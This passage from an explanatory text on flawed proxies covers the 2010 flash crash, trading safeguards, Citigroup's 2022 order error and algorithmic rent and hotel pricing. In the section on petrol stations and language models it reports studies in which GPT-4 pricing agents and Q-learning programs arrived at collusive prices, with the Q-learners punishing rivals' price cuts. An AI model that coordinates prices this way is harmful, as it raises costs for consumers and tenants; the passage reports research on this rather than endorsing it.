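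Developers hire and pay these auditors. An auditor who refuses to certify projects may lose business, and competition encourages auditors to make shorter visits with fewer or less experienced staff. The organisations that set the standards typically collect a fee for each credit, so they also earn more when projects claim more. West and colleagues cite a review of 18 REDD+ projects in which auditors frequently missed breaches of the rules on protecting local communities. When auditors did find breaches, they often accepted the developer's explanation without requiring real changes.

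Changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked can help. West and colleagues cite a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat in which Esther Duflo and other economists assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

Carbon auditors, however, check whether a project has followed the rules, not whether the rules are sound. California's forest owners could earn excess credits while measuring accurately and using a baseline the regulator allowed. Even a completely independent auditor would have had to approve those credits.

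## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: trading volume as a measure of liquidity

People who supervise automated trading may have only minutes to act, compared with the months that carbon auditors have to examine a project. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators traced the fall largely to a program selling $4.1 billion of futures for an investment fund. The fund wanted to sell without pushing the price down, so its program used recent trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb.

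### Futures, liquidity and execution algorithms

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-mini, the contract in this case, follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the two sides settle the difference in cash. One contract is worth $50 times the index, which was about $55,000 on 6 May 2010. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if share prices fall, it gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares.

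Liquidity is the ease with which traders can buy or sell a large amount without moving the price. It depends partly on depth, the number of contracts that other traders have offered to buy or sell near the current price. These offers are listed in an electronic order book. A trader who wants to sell more contracts than the highest bidders have offered to buy has to accept lower bids.

Large investors use execution algorithms, which split an order into small pieces and decide when to send each one. Some follow a timetable, some slow down when the price moves too far, and some trade a fixed share of the market's volume. These algorithms often trade with high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second for a small profit on each trade and rarely keep what they buy.

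### The sell program

The fullest account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Bad economic news from Europe had pushed the main indices down by more than 4 per cent that day. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

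The same company had sold a similar amount within the previous year, combining orders entered by hand with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The staffs remark that a customer choosing how to execute a large order is also choosing how much human judgement to involve.

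The program and the fast traders affected each other in a loop.

1. The program sold contracts in proportion to the previous minute's volume.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of them, soon reached the most they were willing to hold, and began to sell.
3. With too few long-term buyers, they sold largely to one another, and every resale counted as volume.
4. The higher volume raised the program's target, so it sold faster.
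5. The extra selling pushed the price down further, while many possible buyers were unable or unwilling to step in so quickly.

| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts. High-frequency traders then build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The price falls about 3 per cent. |
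| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts and add about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2:45:28 | Bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 per cent of the depth that morning. The exchange pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop. |

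In the 15 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. Trading volume was very high, but hardly any of it came from traders who meant to keep the contracts.

Some long-term buyers remained in the market. Between 2:32 and 2:45 they bought about 50,000 contracts net, roughly ten times as many as in the same minutes of the three previous days. But long-term sellers sold more than 80,000, about 15 times as many as usual, and the program sold about 35,000 of those.

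A safeguard called Stop Logic triggered the pause automatically at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that it stops trading when a chain of automatic sales would carry the price outside a preset range, which was six index points for the E-mini. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then set a new price by auction. Five seconds is very little time for a person to judge a market, so programs probably placed many of the new bids.

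### Why volume stopped tracking liquidity

Suppose long-term investors are willing to buy D contracts a minute, and each contract changes hands n times on its way from the original seller to one of them. Volume is then nD contracts a minute. A program that sells 9 per cent of volume sells 0.09nD contracts a minute, which is 0.09n times the amount long-term investors are willing to buy.

| | Long-term buying, D | Changes of hands, n | Volume | Program's sales | Share of long-term buying |
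|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet minute | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 360 | 36% |
| Busy minute | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 720 | 36% |
| Crash minute | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 180% |

Volume is a good proxy for liquidity as long as the number of times each contract changes hands stays steady. If twice as many long-term buyers arrive, volume doubles, and the program can safely sell twice as much. In the crash minute, volume is five times its quiet level only because traders pass the same contracts around more often. The program still sells more in response, and this is more than long-term investors will take, even if nobody else is selling.

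These numbers are invented, but under the formula, the program sells more than all long-term buyers buy once n exceeds about 11. At that point its own sales can also keep it selling. If it sells 100 contracts and each changes hands 12 times within the minute, those trades add 1,200 to volume, which adds 108 contracts to the program's next target. This is extremal Goodhart, because the market had moved outside its usual range, and also causal Goodhart, because the program's own sales raised the volume it was following.

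### From futures to shares

Some traders bought the falling E-minis and immediately sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had trading systems that paused automatically after a sharp move so that staff could assess the situation. Some of these firms then traded less or withdrew from the market. This was a reasonable precaution for each firm, but because many took it at the same time, some shares had hardly any buyers left.

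Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. A few traded shares for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000 each. These were placeholder prices, which firms post when they have to quote a price but do not want to trade. The exchanges later cancelled all the trades that were at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, but let the others stand, so anyone who had sold at 59 per cent below it had to accept the loss.

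### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, answered the staffs' report a day after its publication. It called the sale a legitimate hedge and said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. The fund sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes a similar defence from the fund company, Waddell & Reed, which said that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

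The percentages are a weak defence because they compare the sale with volume, which had become an unreliable measure of liquidity. The sale was large compared with long-term buying. During the fall, long-term buyers took 50,000 contracts, while the program sold 35,000 and other long-term sellers sold about 45,000. Without the program, long-term buying would have exceeded long-term selling, although buyers might have taken fewer contracts at higher prices. The program's low share of volume in the minutes when prices fell fastest may also partly reflect its design, which set sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles within a minute, that is only 4.5 per cent of the current minute's volume.

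CME's point about the recovery is stronger. The program sold about 40,000 contracts in the five or six minutes after the pause, considerably faster than before it, but buyers had returned and the price rose. So the program's speed alone cannot explain the crash. Its slower selling before the pause did much more damage, when buyers were scarce.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the part played by fast traders, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the account on each side. They classed the 16 most active short-term trading accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up 34 per cent of volume on the three previous days and 29 per cent on 6 May, but they traded more than usual that day because total volume had more than doubled. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts over the four days. The relationship between their trading and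 price changes did not change significantly during the crash.

The fast traders therefore seem to have behaved as they always did. They had never been able or willing to hold anything near 75,000 contracts, and their normal trading made the market look much deeper than it was. But they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, while the price was falling steeply. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. The draft and the official account are not independent, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official account drew on an early version of their analysis.

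Another explanation is that the links between markets broke down. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, offer "suggestive evidence" that traders stopped evening out prices between trading venues. A large seller in one market could then rely only on the buyers there. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the first shares whose prices diverged between venues were also the first to crash. This explanation is compatible with the staffs' account, and may explain why the sale did so much harm when the market had absorbed one of that size before.

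In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. His program placed very large sell orders a few steps above the current price, moved them as the price changed, and cancelled them before anyone could accept, a practice called spoofing. Other traders read the order book as a sign of supply and demand, so a false sell order can push the price down without a sale. Spoofing is adversarial Goodhart with order-book depth as the proxy instead of trading volume.

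Navinder Singh Sarao admitted that on 6 May his program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the book, and he accepted that they had contributed to an extreme imbalance. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In the related criminal case, he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge gave him a year of home detention in 2020 because he had helped the government to identify other cheats.

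Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, more than five minutes before prices reached their lowest point. He also admitted manipulating the market on at least 11 other days, none of which is remembered for a similar crash. His orders probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but the timing makes it hard to treat them as the main cause.

### The safeguards

The United States had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a large fall, but the drop on 6 May was too small to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the thresholds and added controls on single shares and individual firms. MiFID II, a European Union law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018, included detailed duties for algorithmic trading.

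| Safeguard | How it works | Where people use judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent in a day, and until the next day if it falls 20 per cent. | Regulators and exchanges set the thresholds. Traders can reconsider during a halt. |
| Price bands for single shares | Exchanges reject trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. | Regulators and exchanges set the width of the band. |
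| US market access rule | Brokers must check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange and block those that exceed set limits or look like errors. | Each broker sets and reviews its limits. |
| EU monitoring duty | The trader in charge and a separate risk team watch algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. | Staff interpret the alerts and decide what to do. |
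| EU kill function | A firm must be able to cancel all its waiting orders at once. | Somebody has to decide to use it. |

Only the two EU duties depend on a person noticing a problem as it happens. The others have people make the judgement earlier, in calmer conditions, as a harvest control rule does for fishing quotas.

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. Until then, some brokers let clients send orders under the broker's name with almost no checks. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper commissioned by the trading firm Knight Capital, supported the SEC's proposal because poorly capitalised brokers that allowed this could endanger others. The SEC later brought its first case under the rule against Knight. Knight's staff had failed to install new software on one of eight servers, and on 1 August 2012 old code on that server sent out millions of unintended orders.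 Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them. Once the losses began, staff looked for the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was their main intervention, and it made the failure worse because those servers began sending unintended orders too.

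### Citigroup's error of May 2022

A mistake at Citigroup's London trading business tested nearly all of these firm-level controls in one morning. *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, describes the events and imposes a £27.8 million fine on the firm. Britain had kept the EU rules on algorithmic trading after Brexit.

On 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order for about $444 billion.

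The trader checked the total, but the system could not get the latest price from an outside data feed, so it used −1, multiplied that by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000. That was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value. The trader's mistake resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were "soft" warnings, which the trader could dismiss, and one click dismissed them all. The soft warning about the total value gave no figure because of the missing market data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

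| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 per cent from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The execution algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, and a faster one could have done much more damage.

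Two groups of staff were supposed to catch such errors. The desk that normally monitored the firm's own algorithms had handed that job to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. The second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. As the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. They learned that their own firm was the cause only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the order. A separate risk team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts about large orders. That team emailed 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

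The trader was the first to notice. At 9:07 a.m. he or she opened another program, which showed the desk's overall exposure to the market, expecting to see a positive figure of $1.075 billion. It showed minus $800 million and was changing fast. The trader went back, found the mistake in the order and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The check helped because the figure was calculated separately from the faulty one and the trader knew what it ought to show, neither of which was true of the 711 warnings.

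A hard block on the total value of such orders would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the firm introduced one in London only after the error, within two weeks. Automatic limits can also go out of date. One control suspended sales of a share after its price moved 5 per cent, and in March 2020 staff raised that limit to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the error, and on the day of the error the control suspended only eight orders.

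A second British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm £33.9 million for breaching rules that included its rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024). According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator, this was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Whether pauses and price bands work

The five-second pause in 2010 is the most encouraging case, though the recovery that followed doesn't show that the pause caused it. Market-wide halts have a more mixed record. The new US circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the breakers had worked as intended. But on 16 March the S&P 500 fell by about 5 more percentage points after the halt and closed 12 per cent down. A pause gives buyers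 time to arrive, which helps if prices have fallen because there were too few of them, but not if investors have good reason to think that shares are worth less.

The prospect of a halt can also encourage selling. In January 2016 China introduced rules that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading under the new rules and again three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped. The authorities suspended the rules after four days of trading.

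The American price bands were first severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The bands set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products (funds that investors trade like shares). They prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010, but the repeated pauses made it hard for traders to value the funds, because many of the shares they held were not trading either. In a research note about that morning, the SEC reported that volume in the largest companies' shares just after the opening was more than five times its normal level, while order-book depth was much lower than usual. A program that sold a fixed percentage of volume would have sold more than five times as fast as on a normal morning, with fewer buyers waiting.

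## Pricing software for rents and hotel rooms

A landlord who tells a program to maximise profit gives it an objective very close to the landlord's own goal. But the public's goal is to have plenty of homes and hotel rooms at prices people can afford. Profit can serve as a rough proxy for that goal while firms compete, because a firm that charges too much loses customers to its rivals. If the firms stop competing, they can all earn more by serving customers worse.

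Suppose two landlords each let 100 flats at $1,500 a month. If one raises the rent to $1,600 and the other does not, the first loses 12 tenants and takes in $140,800 instead of $150,000. If both raise the rent, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go nearby, so only four leave each building and each landlord takes in $153,600. The same income-maximising program will therefore keep the rent at $1,500 if it predicts that the rival will do so, but raise it to $1,600 if it predicts that the rival will follow. When both rents rise, each landlord gains $3,600 a month, while the remaining tenants in each building pay a total of $9,600 more.

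In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whatever its effects. A firm that sets a high price independently, even after watching its rivals, does not violate that section. Courts therefore have to decide whether competitors who use the same pricing software have made an agreement.

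### How RealPage's software recommended rents

RealPage is the largest American supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) gives the government's account of how RealPage's two main products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, worked. RealPage settled without admitting that this account was true.

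1. RealPage collected private data from competing landlords' management systems, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.
2. It trained models on the pooled data. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building, and two others predict whether a current tenant will renew.
3. When a landlord ran the software, it combined the models' predictions with other inputs, including competitors' private data, and recommended a rent for each floor plan.
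4. Special rules called guardrails could override the models' result.
5. The landlord accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation, or switched on a feature that accepted recommendations automatically.

The software's guardrails favoured higher rents. It used competitors' data to set a price floor and a price ceiling, and would recommend rents above the ceiling but never below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,900 and the ceiling is $2,100, and the models calculate rents of $1,800 in a weak month and $2,200 in a strong one, an average of $2,000. The software would recommend $1,900 and $2,200, an average of $2,050. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy.

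According to the government's complaint, staff could also accept a recommendation more easily than reject it. A property manager who wanted a different rent had to give a business reason, and one of RealPage's pricing advisers could take the disagreement to the manager's superiors. RealPage also held meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies and market trends. According to the Justice Department, both RealPage and landlords described the expected result by saying that a rising tide lifts all ships.

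These allegations describe two separate ways to weaken competition. With private data, a landlord can work out how far rents can rise before tenants leave for the building next door. If the landlord next door uses the same pricing method, the two are also more likely to raise rents at the same time. Removing the private data would solve only part of the problem if landlords still used the same method.

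### The effect on rents

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim worked out which managers of American apartment buildings had adopted pricing software and when, then studied the buildings' rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents faster in good times, but also cut them faster in bad times and kept more flats occupied. A landlord who responds quickly to demand would do this without colluding, and tenants gain from the faster cuts in a recession.

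Calder-Wang and Kim then compared two models of how the landlords using the software set rents. In one, each landlord maximised its own profit. In the other, the landlords set rents as though they were maximising their combined profit. The second model fitted the data better. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each of some 4.2 million affected flats.

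In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers built on this work and arrived at a higher average of $70 a month in buildings that used pricing algorithms. It put the total cost to renters in 2023 at $3.8 billion and considered that a low estimate. By comparison, $25 a month for 4.2 million flats comes to about $1.3 billion a year. Both estimates depend heavily on the method and the period. They also depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which, like the baseline for a carbon credit, nobody can observe.

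RealPage says that landlords set their own rents and can reject its recommendations. Its lawyer has argued that the pooled data were aggregated and anonymous and included rents that landlords usually advertise anyway, and that using the data led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. The findings on recessions give this some support, but the comparison of the two models still pointed to coordination after allowing for quicker responses to demand.

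### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

The landlords who used RealPage shared a software supplier. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello asked whether separate pricing programs could arrive at high prices without a common supplier, shared data or an instruction to cooperate. They simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices.

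The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with a score for every price in every situation, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updated the score of the price it had just charged:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

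Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95 in this experiment. Like the fishing agents, the programs chose largely at random at first and gradually shifted towards the choices with the highest scores.

The paper's demand formula gives the following profits per period.

| Prices | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|
| Competitive: both charge 1.47, and neither could gain by changing its price alone | 0.22 |
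| Joint maximum: both charge 1.92 | 0.34 |
| One firm cuts to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 | 0.41 for the firm that cuts, 0.20 for the other |

Calvano and his co-authors measured collusion by how far average profits rose from the competitive level towards the joint maximum:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (maximum profit − competitive profit).

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the programs earned as much as a perfect cartel. In the main experiment, the average gain was about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, so adding competitors did not restore competitive prices.

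The programs might have earned high profits without learning to collude, if they had failed to discover that cutting the price pays. To test this, the researchers waited until both programs had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both returned to roughly the old level over the next few periods. The forced cut usually cost the firm more than it gained.

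The table shows why such a response discourages price cuts. A firm that undercuts the joint maximum gains about 0.07 in that period. If the rival responds and both charge the competitive price for just one period, the firm loses about 0.11 after discounting. Executives in a cartel rely on the same threat. These programs learned to use it by trial and error and exchanged no messages, so prosecutors would have found no agreement.

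### Petrol stations and language models

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent and faster price adjustments. Stations with no nearby competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins did not rise if only one adopted it. If both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study.

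Better demand predictions alone do not easily explain that pattern, since a local monopolist would also profit from them. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. But the researchers had to infer adoption from prices and could not inspect the software. They also could not rule out that competing stations had the same supplier, so the high margins might have come from a common design rather than from learning.

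Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) tested pricing by language models, mainly GPT-4, in a simulated market much like Calvano's. In each of 300 periods, the model received a record of recent prices and profits along with notes it had written earlier, and then chose a price. The researchers instructed it to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Two such agents soon reached prices well above the competitive level.

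Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the researchers added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and when the researchers edited such concerns into the plans, the agents tended to charge more. A shop owner could easily write the instructions that led to higher prices without intending that result.

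### High prices without threats

Theoretical work suggests that regulators could not solve the problem just by inspecting programs for threats and banning those that punish price cuts. The central result is in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, a 2024 paper by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina, Sampath Kannan, Aaron Roth and Juba Ziani. *Quanta Magazine* reported on the work in 2025.

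One seller in their model uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over a long period earns about as much as the seller would have made by always charging the best single price in hindsight. The algorithm learns only from which prices have been profitable and contains no plan to punish anyone. The other seller knows this and chooses its own pricing accordingly.

In a simplified case, two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing. Each day one customer, who will pay up to $10, buys from the cheaper shop.

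1. If shop B always charges $8, shop A learns to charge $7.99, and B sells nothing. The same happens at any other fixed price.
2. Suppose that B instead tosses a coin each morning, charging $10 on heads and $4 on tails, and ignores A's prices entirely.
3. A can charge $3.99 and sell every day, or charge $9.99 and sell only on B's $10 days, for an average of about $5 a day. A learns to charge $9.99.
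4. B sells on its $4 days and earns an average of $2 a day, which is more than any fixed price would bring it in the long run.
5. The customer pays about $7 on average. If the shops had kept undercutting each other, the price would have fallen to almost nothing.

An inspector would find no threat in either program, because A only maximises its profit given B's prices, and B sets its prices by coin toss, regardless of what A does. The paper proves that prices close to the monopoly level arise in this way when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other optimises at least moderately well.

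Other theorists have proposed a stricter test, called "no swap regret". An algorithm passes if it could not have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, for example by charging $6 each time it had charged $7. When all sellers' algorithms pass, prices become competitive in some standard models. Jason Hartline and colleagues have suggested that regulators could audit a seller's data to check whether its algorithm passes. But a seller may earn more with an algorithm that fails the test, as shop B does, so an audit would have to be compulsory.

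### Is the learning too slow or too fragile to matter?

Calvano's programs needed roughly 850,000 periods on average to settle. A shop that changed its price once a day would wait more than 2,300 years, and one that changed it every five minutes would wait about eight years. Costs, products and competitors would have changed by then. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel (2022) argue for these reasons that Q-learning is a poor guide to what firms would use, and that the high prices it produces do not establish that algorithms can learn to collude in practice.

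A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulator first, as Boettiger's group did with its fishing agents. The program might then depend too heavily on the other program it trained with. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn (2022) trained pairs of pricing programs until they colluded, then tested each with a program from a different pair. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices returned to the competitive level. Collusion survived when the researchers gave the programs fewer strategies to choose from, since simple strategies are easier for an unfamiliar program to match.

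These objections are strong against Q-learning but weaker against newer methods. The language models in Fish's experiments reached high prices within 300 periods, with no prior practice at pricing. They had already learned something about markets and price wars from their training text. The German margins rose after about a year, so whatever caused the increase worked quickly enough to matter. Still, most of the experiments used two to four firms, steady demand and a few possible prices. Nobody has shown that separately designed programs collude in a large, changing market such as rental housing, where the evidence concerns landlords who shared a software supplier.

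### The RealPage settlements

The federal case against RealPage ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. A federal judge in North Carolina signed it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Its main terms correspond to the steps in the government's account of the software.

| Feature | Main rule under the decree |
|---|---|
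| Recommending a rent | The software may use the owner's own data and public data, but not competitors' private data. |
| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from current leases. |
| Geography | Existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas. New ones that use private data may not distinguish within the country. |
| Guardrails | Rents may fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may rise above the ceiling, and the landlord sets that percentage. |
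| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must choose its own settings. |
| Overrides | RealPage may not obstruct them or reward landlords for accepting recommendations. |

The decree makes an exception for new buildings. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable property, RealPage may use private data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The decree lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

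Bisnow, a property news outlet, judged that the settlement largely formalises existing restrictions and stops well short of the ban critics wanted. One of those critics, quoted by Common Dreams, called it a "sham" because "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The settlement does address more than data. Its rules on guardrails, automatic acceptance and overrides make it easier for a landlord to charge less. But the critic is right that private data isn't essential. In Calvano's experiment and the petrol market, the programs needed only each other's prices, which anyone could observe.

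The Justice Department's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, lists proposed settlements with the landlords Cortland, Greystar and LivCor during 2025, and the government filed one with Willow Bridge in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a court has let a group of states pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords. The attorney general of North Carolina, one of the states still suing RealPage, alleges that landlords used the software to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

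Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). If the White House estimate is right, that is about a tenth of what the software cost renters in 2023 alone.

### Two appeal courts and the same hotel software

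Because the RealPage cases were settled, they produced no appeal ruling on whether sharing pricing software amounts to an agreement. Two appeal courts have considered that question for hotels, both in cases about software from Cendyn. Cendyn's main product, GuestRev, uses a hotel's room prices and occupancy to recommend new rates at least once a day.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's pricing software and follow its advice. A lower court found too little evidence of such an agreement. On appeal, the guests dropped that claim and argued instead that the separate contracts between each hotel and Cendyn had together raised prices.

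The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, holding that a contract for pricing advice does not restrain competition in hotel rooms because every hotel remains as free and as eager as before to undercut its rivals. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm with several hotels as clients. If they all learn from it that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but they still compete. The court also thought it normal for a hotel to set prices that maximise profit, since "that is how one competes".

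That last point holds only if the hotels compete, which the Ninth Circuit assumed they did. The guests had not claimed that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court conceded in a footnote that its analysis might change if they had. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts a whole class of contracts from scrutiny, although experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

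Three months later, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit about casino-hotels in Atlantic City in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). This time the guests did allege that the software pooled the hotels' private data. According to their complaint, each hotel continuously sent the software its current prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors were doing the same, and received recommendations based on all the hotels' data.

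Antitrust lawyers picture such an arrangement as a wheel. The software company is the hub, its contracts with the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels is the rim. Without that agreement, there is no price-fixing between competitors. The lower court had found no such agreement, partly because the hotels had signed up at different times over 14 years. The Third Circuit responded that the alleged conspiracy lay in how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards, regardless of when each had bought it.

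Similar pricing alone is not enough to show an agreement, so the guests needed what lawyers call plus factors. They alleged that years of financial trouble had given the hotels a motive, and that the hotels had acted against their own interests by keeping rates high while rooms stood empty. Casino-hotels have a particular reason to fill their rooms because guests gamble. In 2019 gambling brought in about 55 per cent of the Atlantic City industry's revenue and rooms about 19 per cent. A Cendyn executive had also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" on price.

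According to the complaint, the hotels together let 5 per cent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. That would raise room revenue by about 19 per cent, though part of the increase was inflation, as US consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent over those years. The Third Circuit found the hotels' failure to undercut each other so odd that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion. At least one other explanation is possible: hotels that judged their pricing by room revenue alone would also charge more and accept empty rooms, even if they lost more from gambling than they gained from rooms. Room revenue would then be a bad proxy for each hotel's own profit. A trial could establish whether the software or its users took gambling into account.

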